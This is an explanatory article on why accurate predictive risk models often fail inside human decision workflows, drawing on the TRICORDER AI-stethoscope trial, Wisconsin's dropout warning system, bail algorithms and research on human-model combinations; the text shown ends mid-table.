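# Putting predictive risk models into human decision workflows: why accurate models often fail in use, and how to design the interaction

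## What a risk model does, and what testing it alone leaves out

A predictive risk model is a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates how likely a future or hidden event is in an individual case. Hospitals use these models to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, courts a defendant's risk of rearrest, and child-protection agencies a child's risk of maltreatment. A nurse, judge or caseworker receives the estimate and decides what to do as part of a workflow. The workflow is the sequence of people, steps, screens and deadlines that leads from a case to a decision and an action. Developers mostly test the model by itself, on past records. A model can do well on that test and still change little, or do harm, when people use it.

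A recent British trial shows the gap. In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) tested a stethoscope that records 15 seconds of heart sound and electrical signal. Three algorithms then return a yes or no for a weakly pumping left ventricle (the mark of the most common form of heart failure), atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm) and valve disease. All three had regulatory approval. The team randomised 205 general practices. Of these, 96, with about 702,000 registered patients, got the stethoscopes and training, while the other 109, with about 851,000, carried on as before. After twelve months, the practices with the device diagnosed heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the others (95% interval 0.86 to 1.02), so the data fit anything from 14% fewer diagnoses to 2% more. In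 the protocol, published under the same main title (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2025), the team had planned for a rise of 22%.

The first public account was much more positive. In August 2025, after a conference presentation, the British Heart Foundation, which had part-funded the trial, announced in *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds* that patients examined with the device were 2.33 times as likely to receive a heart failure diagnosis as similar patients who were not. Thomas Lumley, a biostatistician at the University of Auckland, pointed out in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026) that the trial had already finished by then, and that the two results differ only in the analysis.

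The 0.94 comes from an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps all participants in the group they were assigned to, whether or not they followed the treatment. The 2.33 comes from a per-protocol analysis, which compares people who got the treatment with controls. Randomisation made the two groups of practices alike, apart from chance differences, even in characteristics nobody had recorded. But it did not determine which patients within a practice were examined with the stethoscope. The protocol left that to clinicians, and doctors use a stethoscope when something seems wrong with a patient's heart or lungs. Such patients are already more likely to have heart failure.

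The researchers tried to correct for this by choosing controls similar to the examined patients, but matching only balances the factors that were recorded. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* notes that the factors that affect both adherence and outcome typically go unmeasured. The study also had more specific problems. According to StatsChat, the controls had had at least one face-to-face consultation, though not necessarily one in which the doctor listened to their chest, and the team could link records for only about half of the examined patients.

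So the 2.33 may be partly real and partly selection, and the trial cannot separate the two. The 0.94 does not show that the algorithms are useless, either. Clinicians recorded 12,725 examinations, equal to under 2% of the registered patients in their practices. If the device truly multiplied detection by 2.33, and the examined patients were otherwise at average risk, detection across the whole practice list would have risen by about 2.4%, which the trial could hardly have distinguished from no change. The rise would be larger if the examined patients were at higher risk. The endpoint also counted every kind of heart failure, while the algorithm looks for one. *Strengthening causal inference from randomised controlled trials of complex interventions* distinguishes the effect of offering an intervention, which intention to treat estimates, from the effect of taking part in it. A health service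 deciding whether to buy stethoscopes is deciding whether to offer the intervention, and the trial is strong evidence on that question.

After twelve months, 70% of the practices had stopped using the device or used it infrequently, according to the British Heart Foundation. The team had set up a stethoscope in each consulting room, given an in-person training session, put a summary sheet next to each device and got the regional health bodies to agree a guideline for acting on the results. But each clinician had to install an app on a personal smartphone, pair it with the stethoscope and hold the device in the right spot for 15 seconds. *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, by Medcalf, quotes Kelshiker as saying that use declined in some practices because the device added steps and did not connect well with the electronic record.

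Ong, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, reviewed 31 randomised trials, including this one, and 22 reported a significant benefit on their main endpoint, so this trial's result was not the usual one. Most of those endpoints were intermediate, such as how long an examination took, and the reviewers judged only seven trials to be at low risk of bias. All three trials that used hard clinical outcomes, such as death, found a benefit. Accurate models can therefore help in use, but accuracy alone does not establish that a model will help.

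### What the accuracy measures capture

A *risk score* is the model's output for one case, expressed as a probability, a level or a rank. A *threshold* is the score above which the system raises an alert or recommends an action. For example, 50 of 1,000 patients might have a condition. With a threshold of 10%, 40 of those 50 might score above it, along with 95 of the 950 patients without the condition.

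- *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- *Specificity* is the share of people without it whom the model does not flag: 855 of 950, or 90%.
- *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who have the condition: 40 of 135, or 30%.

Lowering the threshold to 5% might catch 45 of the 50 but also flag 190 of the healthy people. Sensitivity rises to 90%, specificity falls to 80%, and fewer than one in five flags is correct. Which threshold is better depends on how much worse a missed case is than a needless test, and no accuracy measure includes that information.

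A small study of valve disease shows this trade-off. Hinze, in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*, reports that among 357 older patients, an AI stethoscope had 92.3% sensitivity and 86.9% specificity, compared with 46.2% and 95.6% for an ordinary one. Of the 13 patients who had the condition, the AI stethoscope found 12 and the ordinary one found 6. The AI stethoscope also raised about 45 false alarms, compared with about 15 for the ordinary one. Detection doubled in this study, but with only 13 cases the true improvement could be quite different.

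The *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the condition than to a randomly chosen person without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection* cites an AUC of 0.85 for an AI stethoscope in 2,960 American adults. If patients with a weak heart were paired at random with patients without one, the patient with the weak heart would score higher in about 85 of 100 pairs. The same study found that 98% of the patients whom the device cleared did not have a weak heart. That figure may be less impressive than it sounds, because where 2% of people have a condition, a doctor who clears everyone without examining them is also right 98% of the time.

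AUC depends only on the order of the scores. *Calibration* is how closely the scores match the actual frequency of the condition. Among 200 people with a score of 10%, about 20 should have it. Halving every score in a well-calibrated model does not change the AUC, because the order stays the same, but a patient whose true risk is 16% now gets a score of 8%, below a 10% threshold. A developer who reports only the AUC leaves out calibration, which matters a good deal to a nurse whose screen shows a percentage.

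Two further measures compare groups of people, for instance by race or sex. *Equal calibration* requires that a given score mean the same risk in each group. *Equal error rates* requires that the model miss people with the event, and wrongly flag people without it, equally often in each group. Both sound like plain fairness, yet they can conflict. Here is an invented model that gives everyone a score of either 60% or 10%, and flags the 60s:

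| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with the event | 400 | 200 |
| Score of 60% | 600, of whom 360 have the event | 200, of whom 120 have the event |
| Score of 10% | 400, of whom 40 have the event | 800, of whom 80 have the event |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| Event-free people wrongly flagged | 40% | 10% |

The model is perfectly calibrated in both groups, but it is four times as likely to flag someone who will never have the event if that person is in group A rather than group B. With a two-level score, this conflict is unavoidable whenever the groups' event rates differ and the model makes mistakes. Scores with more levels have similar conflicts.

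All of these measures require knowing who had the event, but often an earlier decision determined whose outcomes were observed. This is the *selective labels* problem. Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and police rearrest 140 of those released, a rate of 20%. The 300 in jail have no outcome, so the rearrest rate if the judge had released everyone could be anywhere from 14% to 44%. It is risky to assume that the jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same score, because the judge may have jailed them for something that was obvious in the courtroom but missing from the data. Medicine has a milder form of this problem. A diagnosis enters the record only after someone orders a test, so untested patients look healthy in the data.

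### From score to outcome

Even when every outcome is known, the measures above describe only one step in a chain. The system has to compute a score for the patient, and the score has to be right. Someone has to see and believe it. That person then has to act on it, and the action has to help. The table follows 100 patients who have a condition through the chain, assuming for illustration that 80% get through each step.

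| Step | Patients left of 100 |
|---|---|
| The system computes a score | 80 |
| The model flags the patient (sensitivity 80%) | 64 |
| A clinician sees the flag | 51 |
| The clinician believes it | 41 |
| The clinician acts on it | 33 |
| The action helps | 26 |

No single step looks bad, but together they lose about three-quarters of the possible benefit. A model that never missed a case would raise the 26 to 33, while keeping the current model and improving each of the other five steps from 80% to 90% would raise it to 47. The true gain is smaller than any of these figures, since doctors would have found some of the patients without the model. Disbelief can also help, because a clinician who overrides a false alarm spares someone a test.

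Few studies measure how large the real losses are. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* covers 50 studies, of which 32 reported technical performance but nothing about workflow or adoption. Six gave usage rates, from 45% to 89% of eligible cases, and four gave the rate at which clinicians overrode alerts, from 12% to 38%. The invented 80% looks reasonable given those ranges, though the studies that report usage may well be the better-run ones. Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, found workflow or process measures in 13 of 275 records.

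In TRICORDER the chain mostly broke at the first step, because no one took a recording for over 98% of patients, so those patients had no score. The last steps were weak too. A doctor who suspects heart failure orders a blood test and then, depending on the result, a heart scan and a specialist review. Kelshiker and colleagues note in the protocol that only 10% of patients complete this pathway to time and target, so more flags would have sent more patients into the same queue.

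How people act on what they believe also varies with the setting, even when the model's output is much the same. Several trials have used AI to read electrocardiograms for signs of a weakly pumping heart. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* describes one that covered 120 primary care teams and 22,641 patients. Teams with the AI diagnosed the condition in 2.1% of patients, against 1.6% for teams without it. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* compares primary care with hospital wards. Primary care doctors ordered more heart scans for the patients the AI flagged. Hospital doctors ordered no more scans than before, but the share of scans that found disease rose from 20.2% to 34.2%, apparently because they called in a cardiologist for flagged patients. Diagnoses rose in both settings, so an evaluator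 who counted only scans would have missed the hospital system's benefit.

### When the model itself is at fault

Some failures come from the model itself rather than from how people use it. Its developers may have trained it on bad data. The TRICORDER team found that general practices code the subtypes of heart failure so inconsistently that the team chose to count them all together, and a model trained on those codes would reflect the inconsistency. A model can also do worse when the population changes. If the earlier model, with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, moves from a clinic where 5% of patients have the condition to one where 1% do, its positive predictive value drops from 30% to about 7%, although nobody has altered the model. Among 1,000 patients at the second clinic, it flags 8 of the 10 who are ill and 99 of the 990 who are well. The sepsis model sold by Epic, an American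 health-records company, is the best-known case of a model that did far worse in an outside test than its developer had reported.

Telling the two kinds of failure apart requires both usage logs and outcome data. The logs show whether staff opened the tool and what they did next. Comparing the model's scores with outcomes, ideally for unflagged patients as well as flagged ones, shows whether the model was right. Xu and colleagues list weak validation and poor fit with workflow as separate barriers, and a single system can have both.

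TRICORDER may be such a system. The trial team blames low use, and the usage figures support this explanation. But Florian Klinglmueller, commenting under the StatsChat post, interprets the paper's secondary analyses as showing that the device's sensitivity was between 20% and 40%. He also says he could not find how the researchers determined who had each condition. This is one reader's account and may be too harsh, but if it is roughly right, the stethoscope would have missed most cases even if every doctor had used it on every patient.

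Better interaction design cannot raise that limit, and with a poor model it can make matters worse. In the clinic where 1% of patients are ill, clinicians would send 107 people for further tests, 99 of them needlessly, if a more persuasive alert got them to act on every flag.

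## Choosing the decision that the prediction should change

Before building a risk model, a team should be able to write down which decision the score should change, who makes that decision, what action that person can take, and what outcome the action should improve. A hospital might write, "On the day of discharge, the ward nurse chooses which patients get a home visit within a week, so that fewer of them are readmitted within a month." A brief to "identify high-risk patients" does not specify any of these four things.

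These choices constrain the model. For instance, the moment of decision determines which data the model can use. One input to Epic's sepsis model was whether the patient had received antibiotics. *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools* points out that by the time a patient has received antibiotics, doctors have already made the diagnosis, so the prediction comes too late to be useful.

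The action determines what kind of estimate the person needs. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, 2026) describes over 100 hours of observation at an English organisation that was introducing a model into a programme to prevent falls among older people. The model estimated who would fall, but staff wanted to know which services to offer to prevent falls. They turned to the model's feature importances, which measure how much each input contributes to the predictions, and found that the important inputs were not things a service could change. Age, for example, may predict falls very well, but no service can change it.

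### Who is at risk, and who would benefit

Suppose a programme has one place left and two candidates:

| | Risk without help | Risk with help | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 80% | 78% | 2 points |
| Person B | 40% | 20% | 20 points |

Ranking by risk gives the place to A, whose risk falls by 2 percentage points, while ranking by benefit gives it to B, whose risk falls by 20. With 100 people like each of them and 100 places, ranking by risk prevents 2 bad outcomes and ranking by benefit prevents 20. A more accurate risk model would not help, because A really is at higher risk.

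Ranking by risk can work when the people at highest risk also benefit most from help. If the help removed a quarter of everyone's risk, A would drop from 80% to 60% and B from 40% to 30%, so A would gain more. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of cholesterol-lowering drugs, which are expected to benefit everyone, but people at high risk of heart disease most.

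But a risk score doesn't show whether a particular kind of help works this way. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) discusses ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. For a patient with end-stage heart failure who cannot have a transplant, a high risk of death may well mean that ECMO is futile. A patient who has had a stem-cell transplant may also be at high risk of death but still benefit from ECMO.

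To estimate benefit, developers have to compare similar people who did and did not get the help. The best source of data is a large randomised trial that recorded a lot about each participant. With ordinary records, unrecorded differences between the two groups can bias the estimate, as in TRICORDER's matched comparison. An ordinary risk model has the same problem, but it is harder to see. The model estimates risk under whatever mix of help people received in the past, so if nurses were already visiting most patients like A, the 80% would partly reflect the risk with help.

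Since benefit is harder to estimate than risk, it matters that some decisions don't require it. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare two people who are both interested in rain. One is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance, and needs to know whether rain dances cause rain. The other is deciding whether to carry an umbrella, and needs only the chance of rain, because umbrellas have no effect on the weather. If X is the action, Y the outcome and π the payoff, the total effect of the action on the payoff is

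dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X)

The term ∂π/∂X is the action's direct value. An umbrella is worth more when it rains, so calculating this term requires a prediction of Y. The product in brackets is the value the action has because it changes Y, and calculating it requires a causal estimate. An umbrella does not affect the rain, so ∂Y/∂X is zero and the product disappears. A rain dance is useful only if it brings rain, so ∂π/∂X is zero and only the product remains. Tutoring a pupil or visiting a patient at home is like a rain dance in that its whole purpose is to change Y.

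Kleinberg and colleagues use hip and knee replacement among older Americans as an example of an umbrella problem. The operation is painful and takes months to recover from, so it is worthwhile only if the patient lives long enough to enjoy the new joint. The team used earlier insurance claims to predict which patients would die between one and twelve months after surgery. Overall, 4.2% of patients died in that period, but among the tenth with the highest predicted risk, 24% did. The team then simulated giving the high-risk patients' operations to eligible patients at ordinary risk instead. They estimated that this would avert 10,512 futile operations a year across Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people.

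It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people in the high-risk tenth who would not have died, nearly four for every futile operation averted. A prediction can't determine whether that trade is a good one. Even here the team had to consider benefit, since the patients most likely to die might also have had the most to gain from a new joint. They report in a footnote that physiotherapy, joint injections and doctor's visits for joint pain did not vary significantly with predicted mortality, which is reassuring but only indirect evidence that the riskiest patients did not have more to gain.

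### When the target is a proxy

Developers often train a model to predict a *proxy*, something recorded in the data that stands in for what the decision-maker cares about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan, 2019) describes the best-known example. American health systems were using a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that offer extra care to people with complex needs. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's future health costs, since sicker people generally cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

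Suppose two patients both have diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. One sees specialists regularly and costs $15,000 a year. The other lives far from a clinic, often goes without care and costs $9,000. If the programme admits everyone with a predicted cost above $12,000, it will admit the first patient and turn away the second, who may need it more, even if the model predicts cost perfectly. Testing the model's accuracy would not reveal this problem, because the cost predictions are correct. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by comparing the scores with direct measures of health, such as how many chronic illnesses each patient had.

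Child protection tools can have a similar mismatch in timing. Caseworkers may be deciding whether a child is in immediate danger, while the tool predicts whether someone will refer the child again over a longer period. Reinmund and colleagues found that such mismatches lead staff to rely on a tool selectively or inconsistently. The mismatches often arise because managers choose what the tool will predict early on, with aims such as long-term savings in mind, rather than starting from the decisions frontline staff make.

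### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin wanted more pupils to finish high school on time, and its Dropout Early Warning System had a prediction target close to that goal. The Department of Public Instruction ran the system from 2012 to 2023. Each year it used more than 40 items, such as exam scores, family income and school size, to estimate every middle-school pupil's probability of graduating on time, and labelled each pupil low, moderate or high risk. About 11% got the high-risk label. High school counsellors were the main users, and they used the labels to sort each new intake.

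The department recommended that schools attend to high-risk pupils first. But according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it gave schools no prescriptive guidelines on how to act on the scores, and did not systematically collect data on what schools did with them. Without such guidelines, one school might offer tutoring and another counselling.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, evaluated the system with records of about 215,000 eighth-graders. The predictions were good, with an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of pupils rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those rated moderate-risk and under 70% of those rated high-risk. The scores underestimated pupils' chances of graduating but ranked pupils as a whole in roughly the right order. The underestimate was larger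 for White pupils than for others. Among pupils whose true graduation rate was 80%, White pupils scored about 0.35 and non-White pupils about 0.6, so a school that started with the lowest scores would have reached the White pupils first.

To test whether the labels helped, the team used a *regression discontinuity design*. The system labelled a pupil high-risk if the predicted probability of graduating, plus a margin of about 3 percentage points, was below 78.5%. Pupils just below that threshold are almost the same as pupils just above it, except for the label, so a jump in graduation rates at the threshold is evidence that the label had an effect. Among 1,888 pupils close to the threshold, the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 points compared with the moderate-risk label (95% interval −2.0 to 11.6). The estimated gain from the moderate-risk label compared with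 the low-risk label was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

A gain of 5 points would be valuable, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are also consistent with no effect. The estimate applies only to pupils near the line, so it doesn't show how the label affected those at much higher risk. Low use doesn't seem to explain the uncertainty, because the team had restricted the analysis to districts that logged on at least once a year. Randomised trials of other early warning systems have not been more encouraging. Perdomo and colleagues cite one with 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils, in which chronic absence dropped slightly after a year and the other measured outcomes, such as suspensions, did not change.

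The team then asked whether schools needed individual scores at all. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as cohort size, average maths scores and local income. They then used each model to pick the 11% of pupils most at risk in a test set of about 40,000. Of the pupils the full model picked, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those the school-level model picked.

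The full model was better at finding future dropouts, but Perdomo and colleagues argue that this makes no difference to how many more pupils graduate. If an intervention adds 5 percentage points to the chance of graduating for anyone who isn't already nearly certain to graduate, helping either group of roughly 4,400 pupils produces about 220 more graduates.

That conclusion depends on the intervention raising every pupil's chance of graduating on time by the same number of percentage points. If it instead prevented a fixed share of dropouts, the full model's group, with 39% not graduating on time, would gain about a fifth more than the school-level model's group, with 32%. The team found no sign that the effect differed between groups of pupils, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a difference. They also suggest that the school-level model's group might respond better to help,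 because its pupils had better attendance and test scores and so were closer to graduating.

The school-level approach misses struggling pupils in good schools, but it needs much less data about children and suits measures that apply to whole schools, such as smaller classes. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that working at the level of schools was "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". The result depends on how segregated Wisconsin's districts are, and the team warn against applying it to somewhere like New York City.

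### When acting on a prediction changes the evidence

If a project has a good target and an action that works, the action will change the outcomes that people later use to judge the model.

van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer, because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and reserves treatment for the patients with the best outlook, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now treating exactly the wrong patients. With some invented numbers, for 100 patients of each kind:

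| | Before: everyone treated | After: only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The model predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will do badly, so the hospital withholds the treatment that was helping them, and twenty more patients die. These deaths make the model look better than before, and someone who monitored only the AUC would call the launch a success. This is a harmful *self-fulfilling prophecy*.

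The reverse can also happen. If a hospital starts giving an effective treatment to high-risk patients who were previously untreated, fewer of them have the bad outcome, the gap between high and low risk narrows, and the AUC drops. A manager might then withdraw a model that was saving lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that both cases occur in a simple setting, where the model uses one yes-or-no feature, the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. They also prove that if a model in that setting is well calibrated both before and after launch, it was useless for deciding whom to treat, because either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only for people on whom the treatment has no effect.

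These are mathematical results and simulations, so we can't tell from them how often hospitals run into the problem. The simulations show that the problem can arise without extreme treatment effects, and that the AUC can rise by more than 0.1 while patients are being harmed. Real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, and the authors leave those mixed cases to later work.

Balcarcel and colleagues use another hypothetical case to show how retraining can make things worse. An intensive-care unit decides not to offer ECMO to anyone with a predicted survival below 10%. The model predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies, as do others like them. A few years later the developers retrain the model on the new records, and it now predicts 0% for such patients. ECMO may have improved a great deal in the meantime,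 but nobody will find out whether it could help these patients, because none of them receive it.

Some of this loss occurs even when the prediction was right. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that a prophecy can fulfil itself by changing only how an outcome comes about. If doctors stop treating a patient who would have died anyway, the death appears to confirm the prediction, but nobody learns whether treatment would have worked. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, although this leaves less data to learn from. To do that, a hospital has to record which decisions the score influenced, which is much easier to set up before launch than to reconstruct later.

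Another option is to change what the model predicts. A *prediction-under-intervention* model estimates what would happen to a patient under a given treatment, such as the chance of survival with and without ECMO. Doctors can compare the two estimates, and a change in how often they use ECMO does not by itself make the estimates wrong. But such a model needs the same kind of data as any estimate of benefit, and no trial will provide that data for a group that doctors never treat.

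### Should anyone decide this way at all?

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to the whole practice of using machine learning to predict individuals' futures and making decisions about them based on those predictions, which they call *predictive optimization*. They argue that the same flaws recur wherever institutions do this, that better technology cannot easily fix them, and that the flaws cancel the promised gains in accuracy, fairness and efficiency.

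Two of the seven critiques by Wang and colleagues are the gap between risk and benefit and the gap between the prediction target and the real goal. The other five are that the population in use differs from the one in the training data, that social outcomes are hard to predict by any method, that adjusting the algorithm cannot fix unequal performance across groups, that giving people a real chance to contest decisions uses up the system's savings, and that people change their behaviour to get a better score. Wang and colleagues conclude that any such system should be presumed illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids these flaws.

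Rejecting a model leaves the current practice in place, and that practice often has the same flaws. A judge deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial is also making a prediction, and nobody can audit how. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, estimates that following an algorithm's predictions could reduce every category of crime while jailing a smaller percentage of African-Americans and Hispanics. It suggests that judges respond to noise as if it were signal. The estimate assumes that the algorithm's ranking determines who goes to jail, and it has to work around the selective labels problem. Still, it is evidence that unaided judgement can be easy to improve on.

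In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) calculated the marginal value of public funds (the benefit to people per dollar of net cost to the government) for algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education. The result was infinite in all four, meaning that the algorithm would benefit people and pay for itself. They present these results as a reason for more development and careful evaluation, but not necessarily for wider use.

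Toronto used a predictive tool to decide when beaches were safe for swimming, and the tool's developer claimed over 90% accuracy. *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools*, a post that grew out of the same research project as the paper by Wang and colleagues, reports that the beaches stayed open on most of the days when the water was unsafe. The city's previous method, testing the water for bacteria every day, had been more accurate. Officials never checked the deployed model's performance over the summer.

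Wang and colleagues seem right to put the burden of proof on the developer, because the developer knows how the model was built and most buyers lack the expertise to test it. Their view that such a model is "illegitimate by default" is harder to accept where the existing decision is itself a prediction, and possibly a worse one. A fairer test is whether the model improves on current practice and on the cheapest serious alternative, which in Wisconsin was a list of schools. One reason to hold a model to a higher standard than the people it would replace is that a model used in every court repeats the same mistakes in all of them, whereas mistakes vary from judge to judge.

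### Questions that should stop a project

A team can answer most of the six questions below without building anything. A bad answer to any of them is a reason to stop, or to spend the money on something other than a model. *AI cannot predict the future*, a post presenting the paper by Wang and colleagues, offers a longer rubric of 27 questions.

1. Who will do what differently when the score is high? If staff would do the same for everyone, or nobody can name the action, there is no decision for the model to change.
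2. Is there evidence that the action works? If not, the team should test the action first, which it can do without a model.
3. Do the people at highest risk gain at least as much from the action as others do? If nobody knows, a trial that offers help at several levels of risk would be more useful than a better risk score.
4. If the model predicted its target perfectly, would the right people be at the top of the list? A model of health costs fails this test however accurate it is.
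5. How much better is the model than a simple rule, such as ranking by school or by number of previous admissions? The comparison should be in outcomes gained, because a higher AUC may not lead to any.
6. After launch, will anyone be able to tell who received help, and what happened to similar people who did not? If not, nobody will be able to distinguish a model that works from one that fulfils its own predictions.

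## Deciding whether the model, a person or both should decide

Once a team has found a decision that a prediction could improve, it has to choose who will make that decision. There are four basic arrangements:

- *Person alone*: a judge, nurse or caseworker decides without seeing a score.
- *Model alone*: the system acts on its own output, for instance by clearing every X-ray that scores below a threshold.
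- *Advice*: a person sees the score and then decides.
- *Division*: the model decides some cases and passes the others to a person. Computer scientists call this *deferral*.

Courts and hospitals mostly have the model advise a person who makes the decision, in part because laws often require a person to have the final say. In experiments, people with a model's advice often do worse than the model would have done alone, even though this arrangement seems safest because each can correct the other's mistakes.

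### The case for the model

Psychologists have compared experts with formulas since at least 1954, when Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In *clinical prediction*, an expert weighs the facts of a case by judgement, whereas in *statistical prediction* a formula combines them the same way every time. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies of outcomes such as success in training and return to prison, and found hardly any in which the experts did better than the formula.

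*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared predictions made by formulas with those made by experts. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while the experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate, which still favours the formula if it is cheaper. The experts did worse relative to the formulas when the data included an interview, so meeting the person doesn't necessarily improve a prediction.

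The best-known modern comparison is the bail study by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), which used records from New York City. The researchers partly got around the selective labels problem by using differences between judges. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. Courts assign cases more or less at random, so both groups of judges see similar defendants. The researchers take the 90 defendants the lenient judges released and let the algorithm pick the 10 riskiest to jail. That leaves 80 people whose outcomes are all known, the same number the strict judges released. If fewer of these 80 commit crimes than of the strict judges' 80, the algorithm has chosen better than the strict judges did.

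The study's headline estimates are that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% without more crime. These estimates are less certain than the comparison between judges because they come from a wider simulation, which had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. "Crime" in the main analysis meant failing to appear in court, the only risk judges were meant to consider under New York law.

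That simulation replaces the judge. In practice, judges usually see the algorithm's recommendation and can override it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured the effects of these overrides in a large mid-Atlantic US city. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they compared her results with what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who overrides the algorithm only to release more people will match it on this test. She will do worse only if she is worse at telling who is risky. The team estimated what jailed defendants would have done if released by extrapolating from the results of other judges with similar cases.

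On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct (missing a court date or getting arrested again) by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% beat it. Nearly 70% of all judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

These results depend on the extrapolation and on knowing what the judges were trying to achieve. The judges who did worse than the algorithm don't seem to have been accepting more misconduct in return for treating racial groups more equally, because they also widened the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

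### The case for the person

The judges who beat the algorithm seem to have used information that it didn't have. Angelova and colleagues trained a second algorithm to imitate these judges using only the recorded data, and the judges did better than their imitation. The judges who did worse than the original algorithm also did worse than an algorithm trained to imitate them, which suggests that whatever they considered beyond the recorded data mostly added noise to their decisions.

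Meehl's standard example of useful extra knowledge is a man who broke his leg this morning. A formula might predict from his habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows about the broken leg should ignore the prediction. Models are weakest in such cases because the deciding fact is too rare to appear in the training data. People can also notice when an input is wrong. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of a child-abuse hotline in which call workers were more likely to override scores that the system had miscalculated.

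People can mistake irrelevant information for a good reason to override a model. After hearing a case in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the less skilled judges became much more likely to jail low-risk defendants. The skilled judges largely ignored such events. A court can't easily tell the two groups apart in advance, because they overrode the algorithm about equally often, for similar defendants, and had similar experience and politics. The one notable difference was that the skilled judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. To give only skilled judges the power to override, a court would have to measure each judge's results, which takes many cases per judge.

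A person may also have aims other than reducing risk. Bail is unusual because the law limits judges to one question. A caseworker deciding whether to take a child from their parents has to consider the harm of separation as well as the risk of abuse, and a surgeon has to consider whether the patient wants the operation. A designer can build some of these aims into the threshold, but it can't reflect a particular patient's wishes unless someone asks the patient.

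Finally, people may be owed reasons for a decision. A defendant sent to jail can ask the judge why and dispute the answer, and "people with your record often miss court" is mostly about other people. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, acknowledge that how a prediction is reached could matter more than its accuracy. Reasons matter much more when the decision punishes someone or splits up a family than when it determines whether a second doctor looks at an X-ray. But owing people reasons doesn't settle whether a person or a model should make the prediction, because a published points table may give a defendant more to dispute than a judge's hunch does, and a judge who accepts every recommendation adds no reasons of their own.

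### When advice beats both

If people and models have different strengths, a person with a model's advice might do better than either alone, which is called *complementarity*. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for it in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare the experiments' 370 results across different tasks, the team used Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

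| Comparison | Effect (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
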